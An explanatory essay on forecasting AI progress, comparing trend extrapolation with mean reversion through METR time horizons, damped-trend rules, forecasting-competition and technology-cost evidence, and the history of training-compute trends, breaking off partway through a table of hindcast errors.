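# Trend extrapolation versus mean reversion in forecasting AI progress

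## The two priors and how a forecast is scored

Most people who forecast how fast artificial intelligence (AI) systems will gain computing power, ability and users start from one of two priors, which are expectations held before weighing the details of the case. One is trend extrapolation, the expectation that a quantity will keep growing at its recent rate. The other is mean reversion, the expectation that unusually fast growth will fall back towards a slower norm. Two forecasters with different priors can agree on all the data and still make forecasts for two years ahead that differ by a factor of ten.

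In February 2026 forecasters disagreed in this way about the METR time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a research non-profit, publishes the time horizons of successive systems in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It reads them as steady exponential growth, which it had summarised as a doubling every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted METR's data with an S-curve, in which growth starts exponentially, slows after an inflection point and levels off. Their inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They thought the data alone could not rule out either reading, and they aimed to show that the exponential forecasts were fragile, not that progress would stop.

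The replies to the paper were less cautious. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, called it a case of "exponential blindness", pointing out that OpenAI and Anthropic released models that kept to METR's trend on the day the paper came out. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander accepted that every exponential eventually flattens, but saw no reason why it should do so just when someone analyzes it. The next model released after the paper came in above the fitted curve.

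That miss is strong evidence against an S-curve that was already bending in June 2025. It is weaker evidence against the paper's other model, which has one S-curve for the base language model and another for reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers began to train into models in 2024. That model's projection stays close to METR's line until about July 2026 and then flattens. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, date the last point on METR's plot to May 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The plot therefore ends just before the two forecasts diverge, so judging between them requires other evidence.

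In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent analyst showed how much the prior matters by fitting four curve shapes to METR's data. All four fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed. The steady exponential curve reached a one-month METR time horizon in September 2028, an accelerating curve reached it in November 2027, and a curve with a ceiling almost never reached it.

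Priors usually come from a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the present one. Farmer and Lafond (2015) compare three sources of electricity in *How predictable is technological progress?* The price of coal has fluctuated within a factor of about three for 150 years, with no trend. Nuclear power has become two or three times more expensive. A watt of solar capacity cost about 2,330 times less in 2013 than in 1956. A forecaster who had grouped solar modules with coal in 1956 would have expected roughly flat prices. Anyone forecasting AI similarly has to decide whether to group it with computer chips, fast-growing economies or earlier AI booms.

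How much error the wrong choice adds depends on the forecast horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast looks. If a quantity has been doubling every six months, trend extrapolation and a no-change forecast, which holds the quantity at its latest value, differ by about 12 percent after one month and by a factor of sixteen after two years.

### Why exponential growth makes a straight line

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time, *d*, is how long it takes to double. A quantity that starts at *y₀* therefore reaches, after time *t*,

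*y(t) = y₀ · 2^(t/d)*

Taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives

*log₂ y(t) = log₂ y₀ + t/d*

which is a straight line in *t* with slope 1/*d*. A logarithmic scale plots that logarithm, so that equal distances up the axis stand for equal multiplications. A quantity that doubles every six months goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 over two years. On an ordinary scale the final step is taller than all the earlier growth combined, while on a logarithmic scale the points sit at evenly spaced heights of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Trend extrapolation then amounts to laying a ruler along the points. A line half as steep has twice the doubling time, and a flat line means no growth.

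Part of the disagreement over METR's curve comes from the choice of scale. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the task lengths, so a twofold miss counts the same for a weak early model as for a strong recent one. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the task lengths themselves and minimised the squared error. A twofold miss at 200 minutes then counts 2,500 times as much as one at 4 minutes, so the few most recent models largely determine the curve's shape. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair because the two fits minimise different quantities.

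METR avoids fitting S-curves because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that no ceiling exists, and neither does extending a straight trend line. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that trend extrapolation assumes continuity and so cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

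### What mean reversion can mean

In statistics, mean reversion applies to a quantity that varies around a stable average. A student who scores far above her usual mark in one exam will probably score nearer to it in the next. AI ability has no such average, and nobody expects next year's systems to fall back to the average of the past seven years. In AI debates, people who invoke mean reversion almost always mean that the growth rate has been abnormally high and will therefore fall.

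The economists Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, studied the equivalent claim for national economies, and their method puts both priors on one dial. Write *g* for a country's growth rate over the past decade and *m* for the average across countries. A forecast for the next decade is then

*next decade's growth = m + ρ · (g − m)*

With ρ = 1 the forecaster extrapolates, and with ρ = 0 the forecaster ignores the country's recent record. Estimates of ρ from data for up to 142 countries were around 0.3 for the following decade and 0.2 or less further out. If an economy has been growing at 9 percent a year in a world that averages 2 percent, a ρ of 0.3 gives a forecast of about 4 percent a year for the next decade. The economy would end the decade 1.5 times as large, compared with 2.4 times under extrapolation. A damped trend is another compromise between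 the two extremes. It continues the recent trend but shrinks it by a fixed fraction each period.

The formula needs a value for *m*, which is hard to choose for AI. Pritchett and Summers could average over many countries, but AI has only one history, so the norm depends on which reference class the forecaster picks.

Three different claims pass under the name of mean reversion in AI debates:

- **Slowdown.** The growth rate falls to a slower norm while the level keeps rising, as when a quantity that doubled every six months begins to double every twelve.
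- **Plateau.** The level stops rising. This is different from benchmark saturation, in which scores reach a test's ceiling and the test no longer separates one model from another, whether or not ability is still growing.
- **Reversal.** The level falls back, or the funding behind it does, as in the "AI winters", past periods when money and interest drained out of the field. Ability itself seldom reverses, because a trained model keeps its skills. Spending and use can.

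Someone who says that AI is "about to hit a wall" could mean any of these. Ge and colleagues conclude that growth is "plateauing or possibly linear", which covers two of them. Linear growth is a slowdown because the level rises by the same amount every year without end, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

### The error in doublings

For quantities without a ceiling, such as computing power, cost or the METR time horizon, the measure of a miss throughout is the error in doublings:

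*error = log₂(outcome / forecast)*

If a forecaster expects a METR time horizon of 4 hours and the outcome is 8 hours, the error is +1 because the forecast was one doubling too low. If the outcome is 2 hours, the error is −1. The ratio of outcome to forecast follows the convention in *Backtesting forecast accuracy* (2015), where a value below 1 marks an overestimate and a value above 1 an underestimate. Over many forecasts, the average signed error measures whether they tend to be too high or too low, and the average size of the errors measures how far off they were.

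Percentage errors suit this comparison badly because they penalize trend extrapolation far more than caution. A forecast of 1,600 against an outcome of 100 is 1,500 percent too high, while a forecast of 100 against an outcome of 1,600 is only 94 percent too low. In doublings, the two errors are −4 and +4, because swapping forecast and outcome changes only the sign of a logarithmic error. *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018) includes logarithmic error for this property, and *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) likewise lists measures of this type as balancing forecasts that are too high against those that are too low.

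The table applies the measure to a quantity that is 100 today and has been doubling every six months. For two years from now, trend extrapolation gives 1,600 and the no-change forecast gives 100.

| What happens | Value after two years | Error of trend extrapolation | Error of no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 1,600 | 0 | +4 |
| Slowdown: now doubles every year | 400 | −2 | +2 |
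| Plateau, starting at once | 100 | −4 | 0 |
| Reversal: level halves | 50 | −5 | −1 |

Suppose a measure stands at 100 and its trend would take it to 1,600. If growth slows to half its former pace, a forecast that extends the trend and a forecast of no further growth are equally wrong. "It will slow down" is compatible with every value between 100 and 1,600, so a forecaster who believes in mean reversion has to name a rate before anyone can score the forecast.

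An error in doublings can also be converted to time. If a quantity doubles every seven months, an error of −1 means the forecast was about seven months early.

METR (2026) puts the error bars on its time horizon estimates at roughly a factor of two, or one doubling, in each direction, and wider for the newest models. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, or 1.4 doublings below the estimate to 2.1 above it. A forecast that differs from the estimate by half a doubling may therefore still be right. Some doublings are also harder to achieve than others. Nguyen and Fithian found that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for an AI system than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, or 3.3 doublings.

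### Scoring a forecast on what was known at the time

Any curve with enough adjustable parameters will fit the past, so a good fit is weak evidence of a good forecasting rule. A hindcast is a stricter test, in which a rule gets only the data available at some past date and its forecast is compared with what followed. Bailey, Bui and colleagues hindcast the prices of 62 technologies up to the present, and Farmer and Lafond hindcast the costs of 53. Farmer and Lafond argue that such tests matter most when the model is somewhat wrong, as any simple model of technological change will be.

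Their model also explains why errors grow with the forecast horizon. The logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a steady drift plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year shifts the cost in every later year. A mistake in the estimated drift matters even more, because the forecaster multiplies it by the number of years ahead.

Hindcasts go wrong when they use information from after the forecast date. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The METR time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes (+0.6 doublings), and that of one version of the older GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes (−1.2 doublings). Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for recent models made the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. Someone who extrapolated from the published figures in December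 2025 would have expected 2.2 doublings a year, while the revised figures imply 2.8. Over three years the difference grows to about 1.7 doublings, more than a factor of three. A scorer who uses the steeper trend for a December 2025 forecast is testing a forecast that nobody could have made then. The forecast and the outcome also have to use the same version of the measure, or the revision will be counted as forecast error.

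Hindsight can also enter a hindcast more subtly, through the choice of data. METR introduced its measure in March 2025 and filled in the earlier years afterwards, so any hindcast of it from 2022 uses numbers that no forecaster had then. People also tend to plot quantities that have grown impressively, so a collection of famous trends makes trend extrapolation look more accurate than it is.

Trend extrapolation can fail in either direction. It overshoots when growth fades. Pritchett and Summers recall that Paul Samuelson's 1961 economics textbook gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s, and that until the end of the 1980s many people expected Japan to go on outcompeting the world. Extrapolation undershoots when growth picks up, as it did in Africa after widespread pessimism about the continent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends,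 has published another argument for expecting undershoots. Extrapolation works well for tasks AI already does with some competence, but it misses the tasks AI cannot yet do, and most of the future economic gains may lie there.

Forecasters who assume mean reversion typically err by predicting too soon that a trend will bend. Alexander's example is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. The forecasters kept predicting that the decline would slow, but the rates kept falling at the same pace.

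The evidence on AI falls into three groups: inputs (chiefly computing power and the money that pays for it), measured ability (test scores and the METR time horizon), and real-world use (adoption, revenue and effects on work). Sarma and colleagues warn against confusing what a system can do with what society does with it. A researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work, by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Inputs are comparatively easy to observe, but they do not determine ability, and ability does not determine use. A forecaster can sensibly extrapolate the growth of computing power and still expect a slowdown in test scores or adoption.

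## The forecasting rules and how they perform outside AI

To score the two priors, a forecaster has to write each one as a formula. Let *y(t)* be the logarithm of a quantity today, *b* the recent growth in *y* per period, and *h* the forecast horizon in periods. With base-2 logarithms and one-year periods, *b* is the number of doublings per year.

### Three rules on one dial

The no-change forecast keeps the latest value:

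*y(t+h) = y(t)*

Trend extrapolation usually takes the form of a random walk with drift, which is Farmer and Lafond's model of a steady drift plus random shocks. The best forecast starts from the latest value and adds the drift *h* times:

*y(t+h) = y(t) + h·b*

The damped trend adds a smaller share of the recent growth each period:

*y(t+h) = y(t) + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)·b*

The damping parameter φ (phi) normally lies between 0 and 1. The bracket adds up to *h* when φ = 1, which gives pure extrapolation, and to zero when φ = 0, which gives the no-change rule. The two priors are therefore the two ends of φ's normal range. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, developed the damped trend for software that has to forecast thousands of series without supervision. They considered values above 1, which make growth speed up, "probably a dangerous option" for such software.

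φ also measures how persistent trends are. In the model that Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, put behind the rule, the current trend survives each period with probability φ, and when it fails the series takes up a new slope. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, gives the average run of a trend as φ/(1 − φ) periods, which is one period at φ = 0.5 and nine at φ = 0.9. The bracket in the formula approaches the same ratio as *h* grows. A damped forecast therefore levels off where the current trend would arrive if it ran at full speed for exactly its average run and then stopped.

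This version of the rule pulls growth towards zero, so in the long run it forecasts a plateau. Pritchett and Summers pulled national growth rates towards a norm, *m*, that was above zero. The damped trend can do the same if the forecaster damps only the excess over the norm:

*y(t+h) = y(t) + h·m + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)·(b − m)*

Someone who expects AI progress to slow but not to stop should use this version.

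### A worked example

Suppose an AI system has a METR time horizon of 5 hours today, and the doubling time has been seven months. Then *b* is 12/7, or about 1.71 doublings a year. Pure extrapolation gives a time horizon of about 16 hours after one year (5 × 2^1.71) and about 177 hours after three (5 × 2^5.14).

With φ = 0.8 per year, the forecast rises by 0.8 × 1.71 = 1.37 doublings in the first year, to 13 hours. Over three years it rises by (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512) × 1.71 = 3.35 doublings, to 51 hours. The trend lasts 0.8/0.2 = 4 years on average, so the forecast can never rise by more than 4 × 1.71 = 6.86 doublings, to a ceiling of about 580 hours.

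| φ per year | After one year | After three years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 0.7 | 11 hours | 31 hours | 80 hours |
| 0.8 | 13 hours | 51 hours | 580 hours |
| 0.9 | 15 hours | 91 hours | 220,000 hours |
| 1 (pure trend) | 16 hours | 177 hours | none |

After one year, every forecast with φ of 0.7 or more lies between 11 and 16 hours, a spread of about half a doubling. METR's error bars are roughly one doubling in each direction. The forecasts for φ = 0.8 and φ = 1 take about two years to differ by a full doubling, so a measurement made sooner can hardly distinguish them.

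The ceilings range from two working weeks to more than a century of full-time work. Nobody can estimate the damping parameter φ for AI to within 0.1 from a single seven-year record, so a damped trend is of very little use for predicting where progress will stop.

Better data on the recent past would help less than one might hope. If the true doubling time were six months instead of seven, the three-year extrapolation would rise from 177 to 320 hours, a factor of 1.8. Lowering the damping parameter φ from 1 to 0.8 would cut the 177-hour forecast by a factor of 3.5. The gap between the two priors depends more on how far ahead one forecasts than on the data.

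How much a given φ damps a trend depends on the time between observations. The textbook section *Trend methods* puts the usual range at 0.8 to 0.98 per observation. A φ of 0.8 leaves only 7 percent of the trend after a year in monthly data, but 80 percent in yearly data. The step length also affects the forecast when the yearly rate is the same. In the example, applying damping of 0.8 a year in monthly rather than yearly steps raises the ceiling from about 580 to about 980 hours, because less of the damping falls on the first year's growth.

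### Business and economic series

Most of the evidence for damping comes from forecasting competitions, in which many rules forecast the same large collection of series. In 1982 the statistician Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published the results of one with 1,001 series, mostly company and industry sales, economic aggregates and population. The organisers held back the last 6 observations of each yearly series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series to test the forecasts. Gardner and McKenzie then compared damped and undamped trends on the same data.

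Damping made little difference to forecasts one or two periods ahead. Six periods ahead, the average error was 17.9 percent with damping and 19.7 percent without. Twelve periods ahead, it was 16.7 percent with damping and 19.9 percent without. Undamped trends typically overshot, and by more at longer horizons.

Some of that advantage comes from using percentage errors, which favour a cautious rule. The median error, which a few large overshoots cannot dominate, was 8.4 percent with damping and 8.8 percent without, averaged over all horizons.

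The gain also depended on the kind of data. In a subset of 111 series, the fitting procedure damped the trend in more than 70 percent of the quarterly and monthly series, and forecasts improved. It damped only about 20 percent of the yearly series, most of which had strong trends, and their accuracy stayed about the same. The competition also included FORSYS, a commercial system that damped every series, a strategy Gardner and McKenzie judged "overly conservative". Its long-range forecasts were well below the actual values for series with strong trends.

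The larger test used the 3,003 series of the M3 competition, which Makridakis and Michèle Hibon published in 2000. Gardner and McKenzie used a fitting procedure to choose φ for each series, along with the settings that control how fast the level and trend estimates respond to new data. The procedure chose a damped trend in 84 percent of series when they took the starting values from the first five observations, and in 70 percent when they took them from the whole fitting period. It chose a completely flat forecast in about 1 percent of series either way.

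These percentages may overstate how often trends fade, because the procedure could pick any φ up to 1 and would sometimes land below 1 by chance even where a trend was fully persistent. The sizes of the fitted values are more informative. Gardner reports that in about half of the damped series, the damping was so strong that hardly any trend remained in the forecast.

The headline figure of 84 percent also depends on the mix of series. The procedure damped 93 percent of monthly series with the first set of starting values and 78 percent with the second, compared with 71 and 57 percent of yearly series. With the second set, the most common single choice for yearly series was an undamped random walk with drift, at 24 percent. AI forecasts usually look years ahead, so the yearly figures are the closer comparison, and they support damping much less strongly.

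The Theta method, which did beat the damped trend in M3, is also conservative. Gardner (2006) explains in *Exponential smoothing* that it amounts to a smoothed recent level plus a drift of half the slope of a straight line through the data. It forecasts that growth will slow but continue. Halving the growth rate in the five-hour example gives a forecast of 9 hours after one year and 30 after three. The Theta method did much worse than the damped trend on telecommunications data, however, so its success in M3 is weak evidence that half is generally the right fraction.

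Gardner also tested the rules in a US Navy inventory system for spare parts. The damped trend cut the money tied up in stock by 7 percent, or $30 million, compared with the Navy's existing method, which assumed no trend. An undamped straight line consistently overestimated demand and would have required impractically large amounts of stock. In that setting, an intermediate value of φ worked better than either no trend (φ = 0) or an undamped trend (φ = 1).

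All these tests used straight lines on an ordinary scale, whereas AI forecasters draw them on a logarithmic scale. An undamped trend in the competitions added the same amount each period, but an exponential trend adds more each period, so it overshoots further when growth fades. OTexts' *A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods* leaves exponential trends out of its recommended set because they "tend to produce poor forecasts". In *Exponential smoothing with a damped multiplicative trend* (2003), Taylor damped the growth factor instead of the growth amount, which on a logarithmic scale is the formula given above. He reported encouraging results on the monthly M3 series. So for ordinary business data, extrapolating an exponential without damping is the riskiest of these choices.

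### Technology costs

Technologies' production costs behave differently. Farmer and Lafond hindcast the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar modules to polyester, beer and milk, using a random walk with drift (φ fixed at 1). For each starting year, they averaged the yearly change over the previous five years and extended it up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with outcomes.

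They also derived how large the errors should be if the model is right:

*expected squared error = K² · (h + h²/m)*

Here *K* is the typical size of the random shock in one year, measured on the logarithm of cost, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from errors in the estimated trend. With five past changes, the typical forecast error is 1.1 *K* one year ahead, 3.2 *K* five years ahead and 10 *K* twenty years ahead. With sixteen past changes, the twenty-year error falls to 6.7 *K*. The two terms are equal when the forecast looks *m* years ahead. Beyond that point, errors in the estimated trend contribute more than future shocks.

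The actual errors grew with the forecast horizon almost exactly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. A technology whose cost fell unusually fast or slowly in one year tended to do the same the next year. Allowing for this pattern brought the predicted and actual errors into line.

Farmer and Lafond found no systematic tendency for costs to fall faster or more slowly than forecast at horizons of up to 11 years. Further out, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but few of their series were long enough to test this. If the undamped forecasts were unbiased at 11 years, a damped trend with φ = 0.8 a year would have predicted only a third of the cost reduction that followed. A φ of 0.98 would have predicted almost 90 percent of it, and the difference from the full trend would be hard to detect in this test. The results are therefore evidence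 against heavy damping within a decade, but not against light damping.

Using more history also improved the forecasts. Errors kept shrinking as the window grew from 4 years to 16, about as fast as they would if each technology had one stable rate of improvement. If those rates had varied a great deal over time, older data would have been misleading and short windows would have given the best forecasts.

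Farmer and Lafond saw clear breaks in some trends in their data. They did not model these breaks, so the measured errors include their effects. They concluded that breaks were neither large nor common enough to make forecasting useless. For solar modules, whose cost had been falling by about 10 percent a year, they estimated only about a 5 percent probability that the 2030 price would be at or above the 2013 price.

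They also found that faster-improving technologies were more erratic. In natural logarithms, *K* was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. For a seven-month doubling time and seven years of history, that relation gives a typical error of 2.8 doublings three years ahead, or a range of about 26 to 1,200 hours around the extrapolated 177. The damped forecast of 51 hours is well within that range. This calculation is only illustrative, because a METR time horizon is not a cost and has grown faster than any of the 53 costs fell. But it suggests that even someone who fully accepts trend extrapolation should not be surprised if the outcome after three years looks like damping.

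A random walk with drift also differs from the usual method of fitting a line through all the points. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) fitted such lines to the costs of 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. A fitted line treats any departure from it as temporary, so after a system beats the trend, the next forecast is back on the line. A random walk starts the next forecast from the latest point, which preserves the gain. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially at short horizons. If AI behaves like the technologies they studied, a model well above METR's line should raise the forecast for its successors.

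### Does progress follow the calendar or production?

Extrapolating cost against time treats progress as something that arrives with the calendar. Researchers call this Moore's law, after Gordon Moore's observation about the number of transistors on a chip, although the name now covers any steady exponential improvement. The main alternative is Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft by Theodore Wright. It holds that cost falls by a constant fraction each time cumulative production doubles:

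*log cost = constant + ω · log(cumulative production)*

The exponent ω (omega) is negative. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates it at −0.38 for solar modules, which means cost falls 23 percent with each doubling of production.

Lafond and colleagues hindcast 51 technologies with Wright's and Moore's laws and found very similar errors. Wright's law did slightly better, but it had the advantage of using true future production, which no forecaster has. Nagy and colleagues had earlier compared six formulas and reached the same ranking. They discarded one, a combination of the two laws, because it forecast badly despite fitting the past well.

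The two laws agree so closely because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate *r*, Wright's law implies that cost changes at the steady rate ω·*r*, as in Moore's law. For solar modules, the logarithm of cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year, so Wright's law implies that the logarithm of cost changes by −0.38 × 0.318 = −0.121 a year, the same rate as measured directly from prices.

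Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production growth changes. If cumulative solar production grew at half its former rate, Moore's law would still predict a cost decline of 0.121 a year, while Wright's law would predict half that. Unlike φ, Wright's law therefore gives forecasters a reason to expect a slowdown and a variable to watch for it. In AI, the comparable question is whether ability advances with the date or with the computing power and effort developers put in. A chart of ability against time cannot answer that question as long as those inputs grow steadily.

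The causal explanation for Wright's law is also uncertain. Cheaper products sell more, so falling costs may increase production as well as result from it. Lafond and colleagues also cite work by Funk and Magee, who found substantial improvement in technologies that firms had scarcely begun to produce. Magee and others found steady exponential cost declines even in fields where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially. If calendar time predicts progress better than production does, a slowdown in AI spending would matter less than Wright's law implies.

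### Why the two bodies of evidence differ

The competitions suggest a φ below 1, while the technology hindcasts suggest a φ close to 1. Much of this difference is probably due to what the series measure. Sales and output depend on demand, so a recession, a rival product or a full market can stop their growth. Falling costs depend largely on know-how, which firms seldom lose. Farmer and Lafond's early work suggested a similar difference within technology, with production more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth.

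Gardner cites evidence that fits the same division. Steven Schnaars's book *Megamistakes* (1989) reviewed thirty years of published forecasts for new technologies, products and markets and found that most were too high. The worst came from accelerating trends. Technology forecasts have a good record on cost but a poor one on how much people would buy. For AI, this is a reason to be more willing to extrapolate the price of computing than revenue or adoption.

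The data also differ in frequency. Nearly two thirds of the 1,001 competition series were monthly, and the trend over a few months of sales is mostly noise. The technology data are yearly, as are the M3 series that needed the least damping. The competitions compared damped rules with undamped ones, while Farmer and Lafond tested whether one undamped rule made errors of the predicted size. None of these studies reported whether a damped trend forecast the technology costs better than an undamped one.

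### Which technologies get into the data

The favourable result for technology may also partly reflect survivorship bias, because failed products tend to drop out of the record. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find but required at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production, which excluded products that firms abandoned sooner. Most of the series come from published studies of learning in industry, and researchers had little reason to write about products that did not get cheaper. Lafond and colleagues concede that the dataset probably has "a strong sample bias".

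Farmer and Lafond narrowed the collection further. Of 66 technologies, they dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, gas pipelines and Brazilian ethanol. This was sensible, since they wanted to study technologies that improve, but they applied the test to each technology's whole record, which a forecaster partway through it would not have had. A technology whose cost fell for ten years and then rose for ten could fail the test, and the results would then leave out the error from extrapolating its early decline.

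The period the data cover may also make the rule look more accurate than it is. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals and metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Those series stop just before the 1973 oil shock, which raised the price of the raw materials for plastics. Even the transistor trend described by Moore's law eventually slowed.

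Farmer and Lafond checked their result by removing half the technologies at random, 10,000 times, and the pattern of errors held, so the finding does not depend on a handful of products. The check cannot correct for products that never entered the collection, and their absence may make trends look more reliable than they are. Measurement problems have the opposite effect. A 1970 television is not the same product as a 1950 one, and such changes in quality add noise that makes trends look less reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond think better data would improve the forecasts.

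A cleaner test would select technologies using only the data available at the forecast date, then keep them in the sample whatever happened next. People extrapolating AI progress now are in the same position, with several years of rapid growth on record and no knowledge of how the series ends. Until someone runs such a test, the measured errors for technology costs probably understate the error to expect for a trend that attracted attention because it was steep.

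## Compute and cost curves

The best-known steep trend in AI is the growth of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) used to train a model. *AI and compute* (OpenAI, 2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The series began with AlexNet, an image classifier trained in under a week on two graphics cards, and ended five years later with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which took about 300,000 times as much compute. Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase.

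OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually and thought it could continue for several more years, but did not forecast how long it would last. Extending the line therefore tests trend extrapolation as a rule, not OpenAI's judgement.

### Where the 2018 line led

OpenAI's figures put AlphaGo Zero at about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP in October 2017. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is the largest known run in Epoch AI's records, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The record therefore doubled 11.7 times in just under eight years, or once every eight months. The table scores four rules that a forecaster could have applied in 2018.

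| Rule, starting from AlphaGo Zero | Forecast for July 2025 (FLOP) | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months | 2.4 × 10³¹ | −15.6 |
| No change | 1.5 × 10²³ | +11.7 |
| Doubling every two years (Moore's law) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | +7.8 |
| Partial reversion towards Moore's law (ρ = 0.3) | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | +0.8 |

Trend extrapolation did worse than assuming that growth would stop immediately. The last row applies Pritchett and Summers' formula for national economies with Moore's law as the norm, so growth keeps 30 percent of its excess over that norm. Its forecast came within one doubling of the actual figure, but this is a single case, and there is no record of anyone proposing the method in 2018.

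Extended to December 2026, the 3.4-month doubling line gives a training run of about 7.6 × 10³² FLOP. If the largest run has grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, Epoch AI's current estimate of the trend, it now uses about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The line is then too high by a factor of roughly 160,000, or about 17 doublings. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At a third of peak speed, it would need about 50,000 years to complete the training run that the line implies.

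The figures in OpenAI's own post imply that the 3.4-month doubling trend could not have lasted beyond about 2024, even if one training run had taken all the hardware spending in the world. OpenAI thought the largest runs of 2018 used hardware worth single-digit millions of dollars, and put the world's total hardware budget at $1 trillion a year. A $5 million hardware cost that doubles every 3.4 months reaches $1 trillion in five years, or in about six if chip prices halve every two years.

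The trend in training compute that OpenAI's "AI and Compute" described in 2018 broke almost immediately. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling in the largest runs between 2018 and 2021, where the 2018 rate implied more than ten. Lyzhov's own estimate of the gap was smaller, with a return to the trend requiring a run about 100 times the size of the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

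Lyzhov was right that the 3.4-month doubling trend had ended, but the pause was as poor a basis for forecasts as the boom before it. A forecaster who, in the spring of 2021, extrapolated from GPT-3 at the pause's rate of one doubling in three years would have been about nine doublings too low by the time Grok 4 appeared.

### How the slope came to be so steep

OpenAI built its trend from 15 results that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough published detail to estimate that compute. This is a reasonable way to find the largest runs, but it selects for systems far above the usual size.

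The trend also depended on the start date. OpenAI later extended its data back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years until 2012, when researchers began to train on graphics processors (GPUs). Most results used one to eight GPUs until 2014, and large training runs used 10 to 100 from 2014 to 2016. After that, specialised chips and better methods for splitting the work allowed much larger runs. A line fitted from 2012 to 2017 therefore mostly reflects this move from a few chips to many.

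Epoch AI suggested in 2024 that the field had been in a "compute overhang", with experiments far smaller than the available hardware allowed. Researchers could scale up quickly until runs reached about 10²² FLOP, after which they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation, but it fits the slowdown in growth among the largest models around 2018.

The steepness also depends on two systems at the end of the period, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. Epoch AI treats both as outliers because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. Growth since 2018 is 3.3-fold a year with them and 4.2-fold without them.

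The amount of compute used to train AlphaGo Zero is uncertain. Epoch AI's current list of training runs puts it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 230 times less than OpenAI's figure, though the two may cover different parts of the work. With the lower figure, compute doubled every 5.8 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, close to the pace since then. The 2018 line fails with either figure. The largest run of the period in Epoch AI's list was Google's translation system GNMT, from September 2016, and a line that starts there and doubles every 3.4 months is still 14.8 doublings too high by July 2025.

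### Later estimates

Estimates that cover more models and more years show slower growth and have been much more stable. In 2022 Epoch AI found that training compute for notable models, roughly those with many citations, record results or wide use, had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. In May 2024, with three times as much data, it found 4.1-fold growth a year, a doubling every 5.9 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives fivefold growth a year for frontier language models since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. The growth rate fell after 2018 but has not kept falling.

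A hindcast from GPT-3 is a fairer test of the longer record. Using only models from before June 2020, Epoch AI fitted growth rates of 6.9-fold a year for the ten largest models at each date and 3.2-fold a year for all notable models. The next table extends those rates and OpenAI's 2018 rate from GPT-3, and gives the error in doublings for three later record or near-record runs.

| Rule, starting from GPT-3 (May 2020) | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 |
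|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 trend (11.5-fold a year) | −3.8 | −5.1 | −7.4 |
| Ten largest models (6.9-fold) | −1.7 | −2.5 | −3.6 |
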